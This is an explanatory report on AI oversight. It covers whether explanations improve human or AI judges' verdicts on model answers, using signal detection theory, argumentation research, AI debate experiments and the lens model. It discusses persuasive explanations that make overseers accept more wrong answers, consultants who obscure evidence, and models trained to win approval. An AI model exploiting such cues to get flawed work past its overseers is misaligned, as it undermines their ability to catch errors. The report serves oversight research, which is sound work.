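# When AI explanations help human overseers for the wrong reasons

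## How an explanation can make an overseer more accurate

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what AI systems produce and decide whether to accept it. Developers rely on it when they build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and when they monitor them in use. As the answers get longer and more technical, overseers can less often work out the right answer themselves. A common remedy is to show them an explanation along with the answer, and in some experiments people judge more accurately when they have one. But accuracy can rise for reasons that have little to do with what the explanation argues.

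The overseer, a person or sometimes another AI model, sees a question, the model's answer and some text supporting it, then accepts or rejects the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares several forms of supporting text. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Many commercial systems show only a summary of the trace. A model can also write a justification after the answer exists, so the justification plays no part in producing the answer.

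An overseer's verdict has consequences beyond the single case. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as the means of catching harmful behaviour before it spreads through training, evaluation and deployment. In training, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they rated highly, so the model learns to repeat wrong answers that overseers accept. The same mistake inflates a test score in evaluation and lets a faulty answer or action through in deployment.

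Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, want human feedback to be as good as if the person understood all the system's reasons for producing its output and had unlimited time to reflect. They also warn that explanations a human can understand may be convincing but given in bad faith. An overseer can fall well short of this high standard for feedback and still score better with an explanation than without one.

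### Three routes to a better score

Suppose a model answers a physics problem and shows a page of working. The overseer knows some physics but could not solve the problem alone.

One overseer goes through the model's working line by line, notices that it has counted the same energy twice, and rejects the answer. The explanation has made a hard task easier, because checking a step takes less skill than finding it. The overseer's verdict depends on the reasons given, since the overseer would have accepted the answer if the model had counted the energy only once.

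Another overseer does not follow the algebra but notices that the working is orderly, never backtracks and ends confidently. In this overseer's experience, answers with such working are usually right. Confidence and tidiness are cues, observable features that help in guessing whether an answer is right, and they can help an overseer who understands nothing about energy. Tone, length and formatting are surface cues, because a writer can change them without changing the reasoning. Shah and colleagues give the example of raters who are tired, or who struggle to assess the content, and may fall back on the rule that longer is better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a search for cues of this kind, and draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a theory of how people judge what they cannot observe directly.

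A third overseer accepts more answers, both right and wrong, because seeing the working is reassuring in itself. If the model is usually right, this too raises the overseer's accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The people were right 51% of the time, about chance, and the AI adviser 87% of the time. They would have done considerably better by taking more of the advice, even without getting better at judging when it was sound.

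Most overseers probably do some of each and may not know the proportion. We cannot infer it from an accuracy figure either, as a small calculation shows.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 answers, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overseer therefore accepts 45 right answers and rejects 15 wrong ones, for a total of 60 correct verdicts.

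Now suppose two overseers get explanations. Overseer X accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives 67.5 correct acceptances and 5 correct rejections. Overseer Y accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives 60 correct acceptances and 12.5 correct rejections. Both make 72.5 correct decisions per batch, averaged over many such batches.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Errors caught (of 25) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
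|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer | 60% | 40% | 60 | 15 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Overseer X | 90% | 80% | 72.5 | 5 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Overseer Y | 80% | 50% | 72.5 | 12.5 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 75 | 0 | – | – |

Both sets of explanations raise accuracy by 12.5 points, but they have different effects on the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. The catch rate is 60% for the unaided overseer, 20% for X and 50% for Y. X is more accurate than the unaided overseer but accepts twice as many wrong answers, which an experimenter who reported only accuracy would miss.

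The bottom row gives the deference baseline, the accuracy an overseer would reach by accepting every answer. It equals the model's own accuracy, here 75%, and requires no judgement. Neither X nor Y reaches it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the more often people follow an AI's recommendations, the less their accuracy can differ from the AI's. X rejects only 12.5 answers in 100, so X would score 87.5% if every rejection were right and 62.5% if every one were wrong. Overseers who move towards full acceptance therefore move towards the model's accuracy however they interpret the explanations, and when they start below it, this looks like improvement.

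Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how willing someone is to accept answers from how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is, on a scale from dubious to convincing. Right answers tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer sets a threshold on the scale and accepts any answer above it.

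Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups of impressions, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold. Sensitivity changes only if right and wrong answers come to look more different, or less; the criterion can move while they look exactly as they did. Two rates suffice to estimate both: H, the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and FA (for "false alarm"), the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. With the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

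d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. For X, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44. For Y it is 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. For the unaided overseer it is 0.25 − (−0.25), or 0.51. A negative c means a lenient overseer. The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, which is a convenience and may not hold for real overseers.

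If asked to pick the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong, the unaided overseer, with a d′ of 0.51, would choose correctly about 64% of the time. X, with a d′ of 0.44, would do so about 62% of the time, and Y, with a d′ of 0.84, about 72%. So the explanations have made Y noticeably better at telling answers apart, while X is if anything slightly worse than the unaided overseer. X's whole gain in correct verdicts comes from a more lenient criterion. The unaided overseer would have reached about 73 correct verdicts just by becoming as lenient as X.

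An overseer with a high d′ may still catch few errors, though. Plain accuracy treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, so it favors lenient overseers when the model is usually right. Y could therefore beat the deference baseline by becoming even more lenient. At the best threshold for Y's sensitivity, Y would give about 76.5 correct verdicts but catch fewer than 5 of the 25 errors, about as few as X.

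Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They tested a form of assistance in which Google's Gemini divided a question into parts, filled in the parts on which its repeated attempts agreed, and left the rest to human raters. The accuracy of the most common answer among three raters was 62.5% without assistance and 64.5% with it. On the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy was 36.2% without assistance and 21.8% with it. The overall figures alone don't show this difference, which is much larger than the two-point gain. The raters produced answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, so the second pair of figures is closely related to the catch rate but not the same measure. The comparison between conditions was also observational, so it is unclear how much of the difference the assistance caused.

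Palod and colleagues found a clearer case in which two kinds of explanation produced the same accuracy but different rates of catching wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen so that few participants could check the answer on their own. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, so accepting every answer would have scored 50%. People who saw the model's reasoning trace and people who saw arguments both for and against the answer each judged 60.4% of cases correctly, against 53.8% for people who saw the answer alone. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, compared with 67.7% and 46.9% for those who saw the two-sided explanation, and 60.4% and 54.2% for those who saw the answer alone.

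In the study by Palod and colleagues, the trace and the two-sided explanation both seem to have improved people's ability to tell right from wrong, by about the same amount. The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation did so, and that traces merely persuade. But the formulas put d′ at about 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation. With 25 people in each condition these estimates are rough, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.54 is not meaningful. The trace also made people more lenient, and the case shows how easily a difference in criterion can be mistaken for a difference in discrimination. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish the cases in which they should.

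### Why better discrimination does not settle the matter

It would be natural to stop here and say that Y followed the reasons and X did not. The example does not support that.

Suppose that 80% of the right answers in the batch and 50% of the wrong ones come with a confidently worded explanation. If Y accepts exactly those answers, without reading a single step, Y accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, catches 12.5 errors and has a d′ of 0.84. A different Y might ignore tone and check the steps, finding the flaw in half of the wrong answers and mistakenly seeing one in a fifth of the right ones. The acceptance rates would again be 80% and 50%, and every figure in the table would be the same for both overseers, because the table records only which answers an overseer accepted.

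d′ measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones in one particular set of cases, but it doesn't show which cue produces the separation. Confidence works as a cue in this batch because confident wording happens to go with being right, and the strength of that connection is the cue's validity. In another batch, or with another model, the validity could be lower, and Y's skill would shrink with it.

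The explanations people prefer are only weak evidence of whether they follow the reasoning or respond to surface cues. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players chose whether to adopt answers from AI teammates, and measured 57 features of each explanation. The presence of quotations alone predicted with 70% accuracy whether players went along with an explanation, and word overlap with the question did so with 63% accuracy. The best predictors of whether the AI was right were different, and included the coherence of the reasoning, at 72%. This looks like cue-reading, but the features may be correlated. An AI that quotes the question may also reason better about it, or may be answering an easier question, so a player who followed the reasoning would appear to favour quotations. Gor and colleagues say that their data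 cannot establish causes, and they ask for experiments that vary explanation quality at random.

Such an experiment has to vary the cue and the reasoning separately, because they normally go together. One way is to keep the answers and the steps the same but rewrite all the explanations in a hesitant tone. An overseer who relies on a confident tone now accepts nothing, while one who checks the steps still accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The other way is to change the reasoning and keep the cue, for instance by planting a faulty step in the explanations of the right answers without changing their tone or length. The overseer who relies on tone still accepts 80% of these answers. The one who checks the steps, and spots half of all flaws, now accepts only about 50%, provided the planted flaws are as hard to find as the natural ones. Real overseers will fall somewhere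 between these two, and the size of each shift indicates how much weight they give to the cue and to the reasoning.

Both changes are harder to isolate in practice than they sound. If a hedge tells the overseer which step is weak, removing it changes the content as well as the tone. Changing a cue may also change how people read. If hesitant wording makes an overseer suspicious enough to check the steps, the overseer will find more errors through the reasoning, even though the experimenter changed only the tone. An experiment could detect this by testing all four combinations of sound or flawed reasoning with confident or hesitant wording. The planted flaw would then make a bigger difference to acceptance under the hesitant wording than under the confident wording.

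In a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences and varied which parts of an AI fact-checker's output they saw. On the cases where the fact-checker was least certain, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when its hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but lowered it to significantly below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong. That pattern resembles overseer X's, and because the experimenters controlled what each group saw, the difference is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. But removing the reasoning removed both its argument and its persuasive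 manner, and separating their effects would have required showing raters the same argument in different words.

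## The view that overseers follow the reasons

Psychologists who study how people argue with one another have come closer than the fact-checking experiment to separating an argument's content from how persuasively it is presented. They mostly used short logic puzzles, and their results are the best evidence that people can respond to the content. If overseers do the same, explanations make them more accurate by showing them why an answer is right or which step makes it wrong.

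### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

People do badly at simple logic when they work alone. In a review that Mercier and Sperber cite in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), about 40% of participants failed to see that "if p then q" and "not q" together rule out p. Mercier and Sperber think such tests use reasoning for something it did not evolve to do. According to their argumentative theory, its main function is to find reasons that will convince others and to assess the reasons others give.

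On their account, people filter what they hear because a listener who believes everything is easy to deceive, while one who believes nothing learns nothing from others. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they check whether the claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that it would be inconsistent to keep those premises and reject the conclusion. An overseer who judged an AI's explanations by whether the conclusion followed from premises the overseer already accepted would not need to trust the AI.

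The theory predicts that people produce one-sided arguments, because they look for support for their own view, but assess other people's arguments fairly well when the outcome matters to them. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1979 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo gave students either strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Strong arguments influenced students who would have to sit the exam much more than weak ones did. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), concludes that reasoning gives better results the more opinions conflict, since people then spend more of their effort assessing arguments and less producing them. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, adds that group members should share incentives as well as disagree. An overseer and an AI system trained to win approval may not share incentives.

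Judging the speaker is part of the filter, so the theory allows that overseers may consider where an argument comes from. It predicts that a good argument can still convince them.

### When the truth wins

Some of the evidence comes from research on groups. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, studied problems with solutions that people can demonstrate within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. If one member of a group understands the solution to such a problem, the whole group usually adopts it, even if everyone else started with a different answer. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

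The effect can be large. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people get it right alone, while Mercier and Sperber report that groups reached 80%.

Mercier and Sperber report that in the transcripts most people changed their minds only once they were convinced that their first answer was wrong. They take this as evidence that the groups weren't simply following whoever seemed cleverest. They add that general intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on the selection task, so following the cleverest member would often have led the group to a wrong answer.

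Confidence is a more serious rival explanation. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy math problems. The pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that confidence influenced group members' preferences more than correctness did. An overseer swayed by an explanation's confident tone would do well when the explanation was right and badly when it was wrong.

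Laughlin and Ellis also specified that "truth wins" requires the member with the solution to have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the other members to know enough to recognise a correct solution. The second requirement is hard to meet in oversight, because people turn to explanations when they cannot work out the answer themselves.

The pattern weakens when a solution is harder to demonstrate. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), groups of four, and the same number of people working separately, tried to infer a rule from examples. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, but as well as the best individual at avoiding implausible ones. This may be because a single counterexample can refute a wrong rule, while no number of examples can prove the right one. The case for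 AI debate rests on the same difference between refuting and proving.

### The same words with different logic

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested the two explanations against each other. They began with three short puzzles, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Forty-two students solved each puzzle and then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author had been. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one in 40 cases and switched in 18 of them. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases and never switched.

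A larger online experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people think there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then justify the new answer correctly. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle from the start switched to the wrong one. People who felt sure of their wrong answer gave it up about as often as people who felt less sure.

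Two follow-up experiments separated the logic of the argument from its wording. In one, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which is impossible to tell, but gave participants the same arguments as before. The argument for "yes" won over only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly. With the original question, 21 of 50 people who had answered wrongly switched after reading the same arguments. In the other experiment, the researchers kept the original puzzle but varied the wording. They drew five arguments at random from earlier answers and gave each participant one. Of the people with the usual wrong answer, 49% switched. The rate ranged from 33% to 63% across the five arguments, a spread that could be due to chance in such small groups.

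These follow-ups are close to the tests needed to study AI explanations. People stopped accepting the argument when its logic no longer fitted, even though its tone and length had not changed, so surface cues cannot easily explain the results.

The test was easy in two ways, though. First, the reused argument is about a married person looking at an unmarried one, and the new question is about two married people, so readers could see, without following its steps, that the argument did not address the question. A misleading AI explanation will more often address the right question but go wrong partway through. Second, people who solved the original puzzles had probably already considered and rejected the tempting wrong answer, so an argument for it gave them nothing new. An overseer who reads a wrong explanation of an unfamiliar problem will not have already rejected its answer.

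Confidence has more chance to sway people face to face, where they can hear and see it. In a third experiment, students worked on the puzzle about Linda first alone and then in groups of three to five. Across the 22 groups analysed, the share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of these groups had at least one member who had understood the puzzle, and all 11 reached the right answer, including 4 in which the most confident member had been wrong. Trouche and colleagues excluded one other group, which had rejected a member's correct answer by arguing that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

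Afterwards the students worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original. The correct answer to the other was that there is no way to tell, so a habit of answering "yes" would have failed. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. A student who had merely deferred to a confident speaker would have learned little that helped with a new puzzle.

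*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used the Linda puzzle to compare arguments with two other kinds of influence. Some participants who had given the usual wrong answer learned that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right one, and none switched. When participants also read an argument for each answer, 62% switched. With both arguments, 47% switched even when the supposed majority favoured the wrong answer.

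Authority had more effect. When the experimenters simply told people the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it. When they also gave an argument, 78% did. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could give a complete and correct argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read one. So even on a puzzle that people can follow, deference alone can produce substantial agreement, and an overseer who regards an AI system as an authority might agree for the same reason. Asking overseers to reproduce the argument would help to distinguish those who followed it from those who deferred.

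Trust in a source may also work indirectly, by changing how much an overseer reasons about an argument without replacing that reasoning. *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019) describes four experiments in which people's confidence in their own answer did not affect how they evaluated an argument against it, but their trust in the argument's source sometimes did. Reaction times and performance on new problems suggested that trust affected how often people went over the argument rather than the evaluation itself.

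All these results come from short problems that most adults can follow once someone has explained them. In a fourth experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, there were 12 groups in which whoever had the right answer was not the most confident, and 11 of those groups still reached the right answer. The third problem concerned a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups that included a child who had solved this problem adopted the right answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who solved it could do the sum but could not explain why the tempting answer was wrong.

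Good arguments can make a group less accurate. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and their answers got worse after discussion. Trouche and colleagues think that the children with the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments, given what the group knew. If so, the children's answers got worse because they followed the reasons. Overseers who lack a key concept could be misled in the same way, even if an explanation's tone and length don't influence them.

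### Why refuting a lie may be easier than telling one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) to help overseers who could not assess a whole solution. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the overseer, known as the judge, picks a winner. The paper's central claim is that refuting a lie in such a debate is easier than telling one.

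Suppose the working in the physics problem, which counts the same energy twice, runs to fifty lines. A judge who reads them all may miss the mistake. In a debate, one model defends the answer, and the other points out that line 31 adds the energy of a spring that line 12 has already included. The first model must then concede or defend line 31, perhaps by falsely claiming that something compressed the spring a second time. The opponent can ask where the problem mentions a second compression, and the judge only has to look for it in the question.

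A false answer generally needs at least one false claim to support it, and defending that claim takes another. The opponent chooses which claim to attack, so each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, until the judge can settle it directly. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, three rounds lead from an argument with a thousand steps to a single step. The judge never examines the other 999, but has some reason to trust them, because the opponent had an incentive to attack the weakest step. A consultant has no opponent, so it can steer the judge away from the false step.

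Irving and colleagues compared this with results from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who reads one side's argument can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the same judge hears a debate with optimal play on both sides, the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including questions of the form "is there a move for which every reply loses?" One side can't easily prove such a claim by listing moves, but an opponent can test it by choosing the replies.

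In a small experiment, the judge was a neural network that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, so the opposing debaters had evidently picked out informative pixels. But they gave the judge evidence rather than verbal arguments, and no people took part.

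The theoretical result assumes that the honest side can find the false step and that the judge rules correctly on the last step. The stamp problem shows how the first assumption can fail, since children who knew the right answer could not explain why the other answer was wrong. A judge who decides by tone would break the second assumption, and the model that sounded better could win without defending its weakest claim.

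### Debates with human judges

The first tests with people found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Paid writers argued for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one, and supported each argument with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, and could search the story. Those who saw the quotations did better than those who had only the story. Adding the arguments brought no clear further gain, and workers who said they had ignored the arguments did about as well as those who said they had read them.

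The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), had writers add a rebuttal of each argument. Its 16 judges, who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. With the story and quotations, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5% of the time. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7% of the time. They abstained on the rest. The differences were not statistically significant. In both experiments the judges could look things up in the story, so they had less need of the arguments, and they could not ask the writers anything. Even so, the results are some evidence against the view that overseers follow reasons, because the quotations helped the judges but the reasoning around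 them did not.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave debaters a bigger advantage. Their judges could not open the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and chosen quotations, but could continue the exchange until they felt ready to decide. With human debaters, the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in a human consultancy, where a single expert argued for an answer that was right in half of the cases. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and there was no significant difference when AI models served as debaters and consultants.

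Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the judges' errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of those in human consultancies to consultants who had obscured the relevant evidence. As the theory of debate predicts, more skilled debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, while more skilled consultants should cause more errors by obscuring evidence.

But debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy doesn't show that judges followed the exchange of arguments. A judge in a consultancy has to decide whether a single case is good enough, while a judge in a debate compares two cases, which is easier even for someone who is no better at telling sound cases from unsound ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability as d′. An unbiased judge who is right in 74% of consultancies has a d′ of about 1.29 and should pick the better of two independent cases about 82% of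 the time. That would leave only about two of the ten points for rebuttals to explain. The estimate is rough because it treats each case as a single impression and ignores the judge's questions, but it applies equally to a judge who follows the reasoning and to one who counts quotations.

Debate rules out a greater willingness to agree as an explanation for judges' better scores, because the two sides disagree. One answer is right and the other is wrong, so scores above 50% must come from telling them apart, whether by reasons or by cues.

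*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debates between AI models on the same type of question. Human judges without access to the story were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, and 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it when they heard from a single consultant.

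Extra polish could explain the result for consultants. If polish makes right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount, a judge who keeps the same standard will accept more wrong answers, and has less to gain on right answers that already looked convincing. In a debate, both sides have this polish, so it cancels out and would leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rose, so persuasive skill must have helped the side with the right answer more, probably because the story contained better material for that side. Of the debate experiments with human judges, this is the best evidence that content affects the verdict. But the better material could just be more apt quotations, which a judge might recognise without following the argument built on them.

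Debates in these experiments also give the judge parts of the story that the judge otherwise lacks, so the rise from 60% to 88% combines the effect of new facts with any effect of the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate with weaker language models as judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned consultants an answer at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading questions with a hidden text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Stronger debaters also raised accuracy, though by less than in earlier studies.

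The clearest gains have come where debaters knew something the judge did not. An overseer who sees that a quotation settles the question is responding to a reason, even if the surrounding argument adds nothing, but one who favours the side with more quotations is responding to a cue, as the trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments may have done. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these overseers, because the right answer usually has more supporting text and both would tend to choose it. Researchers could tell them apart by giving both sides the same number of quotations and making those on one side irrelevant.

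### When the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), removed the information gap by showing judges the whole problem and the whole solution, then looked at what judges did with the criticism they received. A stronger model wrote a program for a competitive programming problem or solved a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a second copy of it examined the solution, decided for itself whether to agree, and gave its reasons. The researchers could check every verdict automatically.

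Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well just by accepting most answers. Debate raised the score substantially for three of the five pairs of models and made almost no difference for the other two. They also reviewed the judges' written output to see how often a correct verdict had involved checking.

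| Debater / judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

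In the three pairs that gained, the critic was also much better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Deference could produce the same pattern, since a judge that copies a better-informed critic will improve. But the judges that improved nearly always tested the solution themselves, which is evidence against deference. The other two judges tended to summarise the criticism without testing it, and checked less often once a critic was present. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effect of checking from the effect of having a better critic, and the most capable judges both checked and had better critics.

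One case shows the mechanism that Irving and colleagues described. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. It reported this only if *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1, because the whole tree counts as one subtree of size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes adds at least 1. For *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program would try to build a tree that cannot exist, since the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge rederived the bound, traced this input and rejected the program.

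To do this, the judge only had to check one small claim that someone else had picked out, not solve the programming problem. The critic's first message was usually enough, since judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time without the later rebuttals. If this holds more widely, a single objection that the judge can test matters more to it than the long exchange in the original theory, at least for models that have not been trained to debate.

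The other two pairs show how such an objection can fail to persuade. In one, the program gave the right output for every *n* from 1 upwards but the wrong one for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program did not contain. It then rejected the objection with high confidence. The objection was correct, short and easy to confirm by tracing the code, which the judge did not do.

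## The view that overseers read cues: the lens model

The judge that mishandled the case of *n* = 0 could see the whole program and could have traced that input. Human overseers often cannot check the decisive step, but they may still do better than chance by relying on cues.

Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later Berkeley, developed a theory of this kind of judgement to explain how people see. A viewer cannot perceive a hill's distance directly and must judge it from cues, such as how hazy the hill looks and how large an image it casts on the retina. Each cue is an imperfect guide to distance, since fog, for example, can make a near hill look hazy. The viewer sees the hill through these cues as if through a lens, which gave the lens model its name. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the lens metaphor to Brunswik's colleague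 Fritz Heider and credits Brunswik with the experiments and measurements.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to expert judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median psychologist's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

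An overseer is in much the same position as those psychologists. The overseer can't see whether the answer is right and has to infer it from what the explanation looks like. Lens-model researchers call the hidden quantity the "criterion", but this report calls it the "target" because "criterion" already refers to the overseer's threshold. A cue's validity is its correlation with the target. Its correlation with the overseer's verdicts measures how much the overseer seems to use it. An overseer may ignore a valid cue or rely heavily on one with no validity.

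### The lens model equation

Suppose an overseer has judged many answers, and a researcher has recorded the same set of cues for every explanation. The researcher uses these cues to fit two linear regressions, one predicting whether the answer is right and the other predicting the overseer's verdict. Each regression splits its outcome into a part that the cues predict and a remainder, called the residual.

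Verdicts can then agree with the truth because the two predicted parts go together or because the two residuals do. There is no third way, since the residuals of a linear regression never correlate with the cues that went into it. The correlation between verdicts and truth is therefore the sum of two terms:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Carolyn Hursch, Kenneth Hammond and Jack Hursch derived the equation in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker gave it this form in the same year. Its symbols have the following meanings:

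- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the overseer's verdicts and whether the answers are right.
- R_e, predictability, measures how well the recorded cues predict which answers are right when a regression combines them in the best linear way.
- R_s, consistency, measures how well the same cues predict the overseer's verdicts.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the overseer gives the cues the same relative weights as the best prediction of the truth does.
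- C is the correlation between the two residuals, and so measures the agreement that the recorded cues leave unexplained.

"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s, because an overseer who checked every step by the same strict method would still have a low R_s if the researcher had recorded only tone and length.

### Surface cues in explanations: an illustration

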